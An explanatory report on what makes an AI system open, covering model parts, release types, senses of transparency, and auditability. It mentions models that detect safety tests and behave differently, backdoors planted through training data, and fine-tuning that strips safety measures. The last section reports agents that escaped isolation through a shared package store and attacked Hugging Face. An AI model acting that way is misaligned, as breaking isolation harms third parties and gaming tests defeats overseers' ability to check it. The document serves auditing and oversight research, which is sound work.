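# Transparency and auditability as tests of whether an AI system is open

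## The parts of an AI model and the meaning of open source

Openness in artificial intelligence concerns which parts of an AI system a developer makes available to other people, and on what terms. The term "open" comes from open source software, which users may run, read, change and share. Developers now apply it to different kinds of AI models, including many that anyone can download but whose developers do not disclose the training data. Some critics of this usage argue that an open model should also be transparent, meaning that information about it is available, and auditable, meaning that someone independent of the developer can check a claim about it against evidence. Judging whether they are right requires knowing what a developer could publish, and a trained model has more parts than an ordinary program.

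### The parts, and how training produces the weights

A language model, the kind of AI model behind a chatbot, takes in text and produces more text. Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. The model combines these with its own numbers, called weights or parameters, layer after layer, to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The weights determine what output the model gives for an input. The architecture specifies how many layers there are, of what type, and how they connect. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

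Running a model requires inference code, which loads the weights and architecture and applies them to an input. The remaining parts are used or produced in making the model. Training data is what the model learns from. Data-processing code filters the raw data and splits it into tokens, and training code uses the tokens to set the weights. Developers often also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights taken at intervals during training.

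The weights start out as random numbers. In pretraining, the long opening stage, the training code feeds in a stretch of text and looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that really came next. It then computes a penalty, L = −log *p*, which is 0.69 if the model gave the right token an even chance and 4.6 if it gave it one chance in a hundred. For each weight *w* the code works out how the penalty would change if *w* rose a little, and moves *w* a small step the other way:

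*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η · ∂L/∂*w*

Here η sets the size of the step. The developer chooses the architecture, the data and η, but the weights result from a very large number of such steps. One example is Olmicro, a family of small models from Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports that the largest model has 2.7 billion weights and processed 5.07 trillion tokens in pretraining, which is nearly 1,900 tokens per weight. The weights therefore cannot be a complete copy of the text. After pretraining, the model went through two shorter stages of 100 billion tokens each, one on selected material and one to extend the length of input it can handle.

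Later training, or fine-tuning, starts from the pretrained weights and adjusts them, for instance on sample conversations. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of an earlier model, Kimi K3. The company used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring program grades the attempt, and the training code makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. K3.1 Pro therefore retains whatever K3 learned, so an account of its training has to cover K3's training too. It also has to cover the tasks, scoring rules and simulated environments used in training, none of which would appear in a list of texts.

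### Three kinds of release

A developer with a finished model decides which of these parts to let go. Three arrangements are common.

| Part | Service only | Open weights | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Available | Available | Available |
| Weights, architecture, inference code | Withheld | Published | Published |
| Training and data-processing code | Withheld | Usually withheld | Published |
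| Training data | Withheld | Usually withheld | Published |
| Current example | GPT-6.2 Astra | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Olmicro |

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. Customers reach it through the company's own products or through an interface for other programs, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. They have black-box access, which means they choose the inputs and see the outputs but can't see what happens in between. They know only what OpenAI chooses to tell them about its training, which need not be much. For an older model, GPT-5.2, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* lists the training data as public information from the internet and information from partners, users, human trainers and researchers. The same sentence covers OpenAI's other models.

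A service also includes more than its model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, are the same underlying model, as Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to all customers, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Customers can therefore see different behaviour from the same model, and they can't tell from the outputs alone how much of that behaviour comes from the weights.

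Outsiders can examine an open-weight model more closely. Moonshot AI put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in early November 2026. The model's page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, has instructions for running it and a licence specific to the model. Anyone who downloads the files has white-box access, which means they can see the weights and internal computations as well as the inputs and outputs. The hardware is an obstacle, since 2.8 trillion weights at one byte each take up 2.8 terabytes, but nobody needs Moonshot AI's permission to examine the model.

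On 30 November 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, a family of five fully open models. It published the weights together with the training data, the code, the evaluation results and 1,707 checkpoints. Pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on a single machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, so a university laboratory could plausibly repeat the run. The models are small, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has about a thousand times as many weights as the largest of them. Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* describes another fully open family, from Swiss universities and a computing centre, with up to 70 billion weights, which is still a fortieth of Kimi K3.1 Pro's size.

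### What open source means for software

*Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) traces the free software and open source movements back to the 1950s, when users of the first commercial computers could read the source code of their programs and developers wrote it together. After companies began to keep their code to themselves, the free software movement arose in the 1980s to defend the sharing of code on principle. The term "open source" came later, as a name for much the same practices without the politics that had put businesses off. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), founded in 1998, maintains the definition of the term and approves licences.

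Both movements rest on four freedoms. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, a statement of the free software movement, lists them as the freedoms to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to redistribute copies, and to distribute changed versions. When the Open Source Initiative applies them to AI, it divides them slightly differently, into the freedoms to use, study, modify and share.

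A licence alone cannot give people all four freedoms. Programmers write source code in a language that people can read, and a program called a compiler usually translates it into a binary, the instructions that a processor carries out. Users can run and copy a binary without the source code, but understanding or changing it is slow and difficult. The GNU Project therefore treats access to source code as a precondition for studying and changing a program, and adds that deliberately obscured code is not real source code. The OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* cites a similar clause in its definition of open source, which requires developers to supply the version of the source code that a programmer would choose to work on when changing the program. Access to source code does not guarantee the freedoms, however, because some companies let everyone read their code without granting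 them. Paris and colleagues note that such programs are usually called "source available".

What does a reader of source code gain? Take a spam filter that somebody wrote as rules:

```
if the sender is in the address book: deliver
otherwise, if the message contains "wire transfer"
    and has more than three links: block
otherwise: deliver
```

Suppose the seller claims that the filter never blocks mail from a person in the user's address book. A stranger can check this by reading the source code, without the seller's help. The first line settles what happens to such a message before any later line runs, so the claim holds for every possible message. Testing could not establish this, because it covers only the messages tested. Real programs can run to millions of lines, and even careful readers miss things. The stranger also has to make sure that the program on the machine came from this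 source code, which for some software is possible by compiling the code again and comparing the results. But the code that the programmers wrote determines what the program does, and anyone with the skill can read it.

### Where the comparison breaks

Now take a spam filter that learns from examples. Its makers collect several thousand messages, and people mark each as spam or not. The filter holds a score for every word, and one more for whether the sender is in the address book. It adds up the scores that apply to a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds 1. All scores begin at zero. Whenever the filter lets spam through, the training code raises the scores that applied to that message slightly, and whenever it blocks good mail the code lowers them. After many rounds the scores might include these:

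| Feature of the message | Score |
|---|---|
| contains "urgent" | +1.2 |
| contains "invoice" | +0.9 |
| contains "transfer" | +1.4 |
| sender in address book | −2.0 |

The source code of this filter is a few lines that add the scores and compare the total with 1. Someone who reads only the code learns almost nothing about which mail the filter blocks, because the code would be the same if the filter had been trained to block birthday greetings. The behaviour is in the scores, which are the filter's weights. There are so few of them that a reader can work out some of what the filter does. A message from a known sender with all three words scores 1.2 + 0.9 + 1.4 − 2.0 = 1.5, so the filter blocks it, and the claim about the address book is false. But the table does not show why "invoice" counts against a message. The examples may have come from an office that had suffered a run of invoice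 fraud, or the people labelling them may have been careless. The score would be +0.9 either way, so a reader would need the examples and their labels to find out which.

A neural network, the type of model behind all current chatbots, is even harder to interpret. Each number in the small filter belongs to a word, but in a network with several layers, the totals from one layer become the inputs to the next, so most weights apply to a mixture of earlier mixtures and have no word or rule attached to them. Shuffling the units within a layer, along with their connections, can even produce a different-looking file that does exactly the same thing. Anyone with white-box access can follow all the arithmetic for any single message, but they cannot read through the file, as they could with the rules, and find the line that determines the result for every message. Researchers in a field called interpretability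 try to recover explanations from the internal computations, with partial success.

Weights resemble a binary in this respect, and training data partly resembles source code. Paris and colleagues point out that code and data generate the weights much as a compiler and source code generate a binary. The Open Source Initiative nevertheless rejects the analogy between training data and source code. It argues that nobody programs a model in the ordinary sense, that even a model's creators find it hard to repeat a training run reliably, and that people who want to modify a trained model do not necessarily use the original data. The last point is surely correct. Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, and anyone who downloads K3.1 Pro and has the necessary hardware can train it further on their own examples.

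People use a program's source code both to change the program and to find out what it does, so a definition of open source that requires the form programmers prefer to modify also secures a form they can read. With a trained model, people most often modify the weights, which they cannot read. They can read the training data, at least in samples and by computer search, but reading it does not show them what the model will do. The OSI's October 2024 definition of open source AI requires code and information about the data in addition to the weights.

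According to Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI*, researchers need the data, code, checkpoints and training record to test a developer's assurances instead of relying on them. Moonshot AI has released a model far more capable than Olmicro that people can run on their own machines. If openness was valuable in software because it let people look inside, what does a developer have to publish to let people look inside a trained model?

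## Transparency: being told, being able to look, and understanding

What a developer has to publish to be transparent depends on what people want to find out. People who write about AI use the word "transparency" for several different things. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023) lists seven definitions, which concern matters as different as fairness and interpreting how a system works. People who build AI systems do not agree either. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of one large technology company who had built systems in which several language models work together. One wanted users to know what a tool cannot do, while another wanted developers to see the inner workings so they could find faults.

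### Three senses of the word

Separating three senses of transparency clears up much of this confusion. Disclosure means the developer states facts about the system. Inspectability means outsiders can examine its parts. Intelligibility means that someone who examines the parts can understand why the system behaves as it does.

All three senses of transparency are in use. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on 100 indicators, mostly measures disclosure, and the average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, according to *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026). *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) classes open-weight models as transparent and closed ones as opaque, so it treats transparency as the ability to inspect a model. *Transparent to whom?* (Kemper and Kolkman, 2019) cites a definition of transparency as the "understandability of a specific model".

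A system can have any one of these properties without the other two. A company that publishes a long and accurate report on a model it keeps on its own servers offers only disclosure. Readers might learn how many weights the model has, which languages its training data covers and how it did in safety tests, but they can't examine any of these things and might have no way of finding an error in the report. Nor would they learn why the model gave a particular answer, which the company probably doesn't know either. Someone who uploads a model's weights and the code to run it, without a report, offers only inspectability. Anyone can run the model, measure it and take it apart, but nobody has told them what it was trained on, and the weights are too many and too entangled to read.

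Intelligibility can also occur alone. A bank might decide on loans with a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a result:

```
Has the applicant missed a payment in the past two years?
    yes: refuse the loan
    no:  does the applicant earn more than 30,000 a year?
             yes: grant the loan
             no:  refuse the loan
```

A layman can follow this tree. An applicant who earns 45,000 and missed a payment last year can see that the missed payment decided the outcome and that a higher salary would not have helped. To learn why the bank set the threshold at 30,000, the applicant would need the bank to disclose how it made the tree. But the tree would be just as easy to follow if the bank let no one see it and never mentioned it.

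COMPAS is a commercial program used in American courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its maker treats the method as a trade secret, but the program is a fairly simple statistical model, and Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if given access. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the method. It allowed judges to keep using the scores, but required written warnings about their limitations and forbade judges to let a score determine a sentence.

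### What makes a system opaque

Most of the theoretical work is about what makes a system opaque. Several later authors build on a 2016 paper by Jenna Burrell, who distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning. Rost summarizes these as deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the workings of learning algorithms at scale.

Publication removes secrecy about the parts of a system that the developer publishes. If the maker of COMPAS published its formula, statisticians could start criticising it the same day. Publication does much less for people who lack the skill to understand what is published. Ethics of AI MOOC's *What is transparency*, a page from an online course, reproduces some lines of statistical code and argues that publishing such code hardly makes a public authority more transparent, because most people cannot read it. This seems too pessimistic,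 since most people can't read a company's accounts either but still benefit when accountants and journalists can.

Ordinary skill cannot remove the opacity that comes from learning at scale. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes two kinds. Large models are opaque in practice because they have too many weights and connections, and too much training data, for anyone to survey. They are often opaque in principle as well, the paper argues, because the system forms its own model of the patterns in the data. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, imagines unit 456 of a neural network holding the number 0.42. Publishing the number would not explain what it means. Published training data sometimes helps more. Demichelis also mentions image classifiers that confuse snowy landscapes with wolves because every wolf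 in the training photographs stood in snow. No weight is labelled "snow", but a person looking through the photographs might well suspect the problem.

Rost extends Burrell's list to six kinds of opacity in the governance of AI and asks whether disclosure would remove each one. Disclosure would remove trade secrecy but not, in Rost's view, the opacity of models that detect tests and adjust their behaviour. Rost cites evidence that frontier models recognise safety tests with nearly 80 per cent accuracy, and concludes that even an evaluator with the weights and training logs may be unable to tell what such a model will do in use. The scheme is one author's reading of six cases, and Rost offers it as a set of hypotheses. One part of the explanation, that these systems learn from disclosure and adapt to it, is doubtful because publishing a finished model's weights does not change them. The evaluator's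 problem is that a model's behaviour in tests is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere, which is a reason to want more access, even if access is not enough.

Burrell's categories sort opacity by its causes. Humphreys (2009) gives an exact definition of opacity itself in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, a philosophy of science paper about simulations of things like fluids and crowds. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly those that matter for whether the result is justified. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

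On this definition, a process is opaque to a particular person at a particular time. COMPAS is opaque to a defendant today but might not be tomorrow. Publication can end this ordinary opacity by giving people access to things they were always capable of knowing. It can't end essential opacity, which Humphreys attributes to most processes in computational science because no person or group could follow the computation. In an example Humphreys borrows from the physicist Steven Weinberg, a computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape in which nobody could find the water's temperature or turbulence. A complete record of the arithmetic in a language model would be hard to interpret in much the same way.

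Much depends on what counts as "relevant". Humphreys observes that one mathematician may count a step in a proof as part of its justification while another finds it too trivial to mention. There is also an old dispute about whether users of a scientific instrument need to know what happens inside it to trust its readings. A model's weights are not relevant to someone who only wants to know whether it can translate Finnish.

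### Three kinds of transparency in one language model

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel disagrees with Humphreys' earlier conclusion that computational science should stop insisting on transparency where opacity is unavoidable. Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of skill and considers only the opacity that competent people with access still face. Creel argues that even they can gain partial transparency, because transparency comes in three kinds and each is useful without the others. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the whole system turns an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

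In practice, a system can be transparent in one way but not another. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same mathematical model with two standard software packages. They knew which algorithm they wanted, but they lacked structural transparency, and only comparing the results exposed coding errors that their field had not known about. For scientists who send telescopes up on balloons, the problem is that cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data. Reading the code would never reveal this, so they need to know what happened to the machine on that flight.

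Creel does not discuss language models, but the scheme fits them well, with one complication that Creel raises in a note. Machine learning involves two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that the system learns. Take the largest of Ai2's Olmicro models. Full transparency of each kind would require the following:

| Kind | About the training | About one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The learning rule | The high-level rules by which the model arrives at its tokens |
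| Structural | Training and data-processing code, with the software libraries it calls | Architecture, weights and inference code |
| Run | The data in the order of use, the random starting weights, the hardware, the logs and checkpoints | The whole input, including any text that an operator added; the settings and random numbers that picked each token; the hardware |

Because Olmicro is fully open, outsiders can learn a great deal about its training and trace the arithmetic behind any answer they produce on their own machines. But if a company builds Olmicro into a product, only that company has the record of what a customer typed, what the software added to it and which random numbers the software used, so Ai2 could not publish that record.

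The high-level rules that Olmicro follows are missing because nobody has discovered them, not because Ai2 is withholding them. Creel describes the same difficulty with networks that classify images. Someone who traced every unit's response in a small network could predict the result, but would still not know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each unit contributed.

Creel gives two examples of partial discoveries. A program called LIME fits a simple model to a complicated system's behaviour around a single case. It might explain a flu diagnosis by listing sneezing, a headache and the absence of fatigue. The diagnostic system did not use such a list, so the explanation only roughly fits one decision, but it could alert a doctor to something absurd. Google researchers also took a network that recognises objects and ran it in reverse to generate pictures of dumbbells.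 Many of the dumbbells had arms attached, and the researchers guessed that the training photographs included no dumbbell without an arm holding it. Creel counts this as run transparency because it revealed a fact about the training data. An outsider with the training photographs could have checked the guess.

### From seeing to holding someone to account

People usually want to understand a system in order to do something about it. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticised the assumption that seeing into a system gives people knowledge of it, and that this knowledge lets them govern it and hold someone responsible. They described ten limits of transparency, which together weaken both parts of this assumption.

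Even insiders may not understand a system they can see. Ananny and Crawford give the example of image-recognition systems that mislabelled Black people. The engineers had complete access to their own designs but could not say exactly where the fault lay. An organisation can also comply with a demand for its records by printing all of them, leaving readers to search through hundreds of reams of paper. If a system keeps learning, publishing its code, training data and test data shows people only what it was like at one point in time.

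Knowledge may not lead to accountability. Exposure has little effect on organisations that can endure it, and Ananny and Crawford cite the trade in personal data, which has so far continued despite calls for openness. Transparency also leaves individuals to find, interpret and act on the information, which few have the time or power to do. Sometimes it does harm by exposing vulnerable people. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025), restating the argument, adds that it can create "false confidence" in systems too complex for people to understand. Ananny and Crawford want people to look across a system, at the institutions and people around the software, and not only inside it.

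Some of this depends on how a model is released. A company can change a chatbot service overnight, so a description of it goes out of date, but a downloaded file of weights doesn't change. The point about power applies to both. If someone finds thousands of private letters in a published training set, the model has still learned from them, and the developer can carry on as before unless a court, a regulator or the customers act.

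Later writers have mostly accepted the criticism and asked what would make transparency useful. Kemper and Kolkman argue that it requires a critical audience. Even if an organisation shares all its documentation, procedures and code, they say, it has not achieved transparency unless the relevant audience understands them. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) repeats its makers' earlier concession that transparency is "not a panacea", but maintains that it can help if independent auditors, outside experts and affected communities take part. The index's makers have an obvious interest in that conclusion. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) objects that many demands are vague, and matches each reason people give for wanting information about training data with the level of disclosure it would require. None of these replies is an argument for publishing less, since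 any audience needs material to examine.

*Transparency is Surveillance* gives a reason to publish less, or at least to demand fewer public justifications. In it, Nguyen develops a remark by the philosopher Onora O'Neill that transparency forces people to hide their actual reasons and invent others for the public. Nguyen thinks this danger is especially serious in fields that take expertise to judge, and AI is surely one. But the argument is about what people say, so it counts against disclosure much more than against inspectability. A developer can invent a respectable reason for leaving a source out of the training data, but if the data are public, anyone can at least see whether the source is there.

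### When everything is public and nobody understands it

A developer could publish everything about a model that works well, including the weights, data, code, logs and even the engineers' emails, without anyone being able to understand why the model behaves as it does. Would that model be transparent?

One reason to call a fully disclosed model transparent, even if nobody understands it, is that its developer has nothing left to reveal. If it counts as opaque, a discovery in another laboratory ten years from now could make it transparent without any change to the model or to what its developer has published. Humphreys' definition allows for this because it ties opacity to a time, but such a change would be an odd basis for praising or blaming a developer. Demichelis points out, though in arguing for pessimism, that an explanation that left nothing out would duplicate the model. It would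 be as useless as the map in a Jorge Luis Borges story that was the same size as the empire. If transparency required a complete explanation, nothing complicated could be transparent.

Those who say no can answer that they ask only for enough understanding to serve some purpose, and that even this is missing here. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) holds that transparency is always transparency for someone, and it is hard to say whom this model is transparent to. Michener (2013), writing about governments in *OpenGov Conversations*, draws a distinction that is useful here. Transparency needs visibility, which means that the information is complete and people can find it, and inferability, which depends on the audience and improves with such things as third-party checks and simplified presentation. The imaginary model has perfect visibility but no inferability when it comes to its reasons for behaving as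 it does. A defendant whose sentence depended on it would be no better able to contest the result than the defendant in *Loomis*.

Those who say the imaginary model is not transparent are closer to the ordinary meaning of the word. People who hear that a system is transparent tend to assume that somebody understands it, and nobody understands this one. But this does not mean the developer has failed to be open. Interpretability research has so far explained only parts of what large language models do, so if openness required intelligibility, no such model could be open today, whatever its developer published. The imaginary model is fully disclosed and fully inspectable, which is useful even without an explanation of its behaviour. For example, a writer who wants to know whether the developer used her novel can search the training data for it without understanding the model's weights.

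## Auditability: whether an outsider can check a claim

If a developer says it trained on no novels still in copyright, a novelist can audit that claim by searching the published training set for her own copyrighted novel. If she finds it, she has disproved the claim without the developer's help. But a search that finds nothing does not prove the claim, because the developer may have trained on material it did not publish.

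An audit checks a claim about a system against evidence, and a system is auditable if someone independent of the developer can do this. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) sensibly distinguishes the two, since a system can be easy to audit even if nobody has ever tried. *AuditMAI* (2024) defines auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant material for answering "concrete audit questions". But it also defines an auditor as someone with authorisation to examine the system, which would exclude the writer of this report, who did not seek authorisation.

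### What an audit needs

An audit needs a claim precise enough to be proven false, access to relevant evidence, assurance that the evidence is authentic and complete, a competent and independent auditor, and freedom to publish the result.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses an invented case to show how a claim can be made checkable. An agent is an AI model in a program that lets it act, for instance by sending email. A firm states that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. Nobody can check this, because it specifies no period, standard of approval or records. Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. The new claim is that each of these emails fell within a permission that named the recipient and the file, and that a signed-in person had approved beforehand. This claim can be checked and found false.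 Another of Zhao's examples, "Our agent is safe", is too vague to check against any log.

The auditor then needs evidence relevant to the claim. The agent's settings include an approval step but contain no emails, so the auditor can't use them to answer the question about March. Three logs are relevant: the agent's own log, the log of the server that issues permissions, and the log of the gateway that all outgoing mail must pass through. One email went to a press address after a confirmation in the agent's chat window, but the server's log contains no permission for it. If that log is complete, this email contradicts the claim. For another email, the firm lost the server's log for the relevant hour while moving its storage, so nobody can tell whether the email complied.

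Zhao allows verdicts of supported, contradicted and undecidable. One authenticated violation contradicts a claim about every email, even if other records are missing, but to support the claim an auditor has to show that no email is missing from the records. Authentic records alone cannot show this, because a digital signature can reveal an altered log entry but not an email that the agent never logged. The auditor has to compare the agent's log with one that the agent does not write, such as the gateway's. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes a similar rule, which grades a body of evidence by its weakest essential record and ranks a system's own account of itself lowest.

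*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning against letting companies certify themselves, and Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. An auditor's competence matters as much as its independence. Few accountants could judge whether a chatbot's answer would help someone make a biological weapon, so Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to bring in specialists.

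If an auditor isn't allowed to publish its findings, only the company learns from them. Brundage and colleagues report that in December 2025, outside evaluators of the most capable models usually worked under confidential contracts, and some companies mentioned evaluators without naming them. Developers could influence when an evaluation took place, what it covered and whether it was made public. If a company can commission five evaluations and release only the most flattering, readers learn little from it, even if it is accurate.

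### Neighbouring ideas

A system can be auditable without being transparent to the public. A court's statistician could check a claim about COMPAS by examining its secret formula, even if defendants could not see it. *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) says that auditability may require transparency, which is right if it means transparency to the auditor.

Nor does an audit always need an explanation. Suppose a company claims that its hiring model recommends men and women at rates within five percentage points of each other. An auditor can submit applications from both groups, count the recommendations and calculate the gap:

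gap = |rate for men − rate for women|

If the true rates are 60 and 45 per cent, the gap is 15 points and the claim is false. With 100 applications from each group, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 7 points, which leaves some doubt. With 10,000 from each, the standard error falls to about 0.7 points. The auditor doesn't need to know why the model prefers men. Such tests work the same way whatever is inside the system, which *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts as an advantage.

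Reproducibility means that someone else can repeat a process and get the same result. Suppose a saboteur has added training examples that teach a model to leak passwords when it meets a certain phrase. A second laboratory that repeated the training exactly would get a model that also leaks passwords. Repeating the training would confirm how the developer made the model, but a claim that the model is harmless would still need checking.

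Accountability means that somebody has to answer for what an audit finds. *AI auditing* (2024) defines accountability as the objective of an audit, but an auditor can meet every condition above without achieving it. In Zhao's case, the auditor can show that the email to the press broke the firm's policy, but cannot tell from the logs what the person at the chat window understood or who bears legal responsibility. Someone with power over the firm would have to act on the finding.

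### How much the auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four main kinds of access. The last column of this table matches them to the ways developers release models.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible | Who has it without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Standard tests, hand-written attacks | Customers of any service |
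| Grey-box | Some internals, such as the probability of each token | Attacks guided by those probabilities | Customers, if the service reveals them |
| White-box | Weights and internal computations, and the ability to train the model further | Automated attacks, interpretability, a search for dormant abilities | Anyone, for an open-weight model |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, internal test results, help from staff | Checks on data and methods, tracing a fault to its source | Anyone, for the published parts of a fully open model |

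Queries can reveal a fault but can't prove that there is none, as with tests of the rule-based spam filter. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible inputs of ten tokens, and no auditor can try more than a tiny fraction of them. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the fault. When a service refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from filters around a model that would comply without them.

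An auditor who has a model's weights can search for failures systematically. Keeping the weights fixed, the auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, then adjust the input step by step towards one that makes the model misbehave. This is harder with text than with images because tokens, unlike pixels, can't be changed slightly, but Casper and colleagues list several ways around this. The auditor can also train a copy of the model further to see whether a harmful ability returns. In some of the studies Casper and colleagues cite, training on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures.

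White-box access can also strengthen the evidence that a model lacks a fault. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tell conservatives and liberals what each wants to hear. An auditor who compares the model's answers to each group can check only the questions they thought to ask. If no classifier could recover a user's politics from the model's internal computations, that would be better evidence that the model does not adapt its answers to the user's politics.

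But the value of deeper access depends on the claim being checked. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied each auditor's size, number of queries and access to the target model. For estimating the gap between two groups, as in the hiring example, queries and computing power mattered more than access, though this result comes from 1,650 tiny classifiers with five inputs each and may not hold for large models. For catching a developer who secretly reports the model's response to a different input, access was decisive. For detecting lies by four language models of 24 to 72 billion weights, seeing one hidden layer made the crucial difference, but more access did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues also cite a contest in which a team with a model's weights and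 training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team with only queries did not.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum auditors need, partly because the results of their queries are sure to match how the system behaves in practice. But this is true only if the company gives auditors the same system as its customers and the system doesn't behave differently under test, and an auditor may well want to check both conditions.

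Developers resist giving auditors deeper access because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues reply that other industries manage this risk. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. An AI developer could similarly let auditors work in a secure room on its premises, bind them with confidentiality agreements, or let them run analyses on its servers without copying the weights.

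### Public and delegated audits

Anyone with the skill and means can carry out a public audit without permission, as the writer does with her novel. In a delegated audit, such as the one the court's statistician would conduct, the developer or a regulator gives an auditor access that others lack.

Open weights allow public white-box audits, and a fully open release extends them to the data and code. Neither kind of release normally includes a company's internal emails, its incident logs or a chance to question its staff, so a delegated audit can reach evidence that no release provides. But the public has to trust the delegated auditor, because readers who doubt the findings usually can't repeat the audit or wait for a rival to repeat it, as they could with a public audit.

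Brundage and colleagues argue for delegated audits of the companies that build the most capable closed models. Publication alone can't justify trust in these companies, they say, because many details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. They also want auditors to examine whole companies, since the riskiest system may be one that the public has never seen. They propose four levels of assurance, with rough costs that they call very uncertain:

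| Level | Time and cost | Access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions, some internal information | Any deliberate concealment, gaps between documents and practice |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some internals, samples of training logs, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
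| 3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Weights, training data, any process or person | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion |
| 4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They wrote in January 2026 that the limited level was the highest in current practice and that the top two levels were not yet feasible. At the limited level, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, did something similar when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Such answers are useful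 because a company takes a risk if it lies in them, but they are disclosure by the developer, not independent evidence.

The argument for keeping some evidence confidential is persuasive for things such as security arrangements and customer data, but weaker for facts that a company merely prefers to keep from competitors. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in demand for audits, though they are frank about how little the cheaper audits establish.

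### A delegated audit at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. The task was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and the terms on which they worked.

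OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators, including what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, and whether they tried to conceal their actions. The visit was planned for two days but took six, because OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to clear up questions and gaps in the data. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. In Casper and colleagues' terms, they had plenty of outside-the-box access but not even black-box access to the main model.

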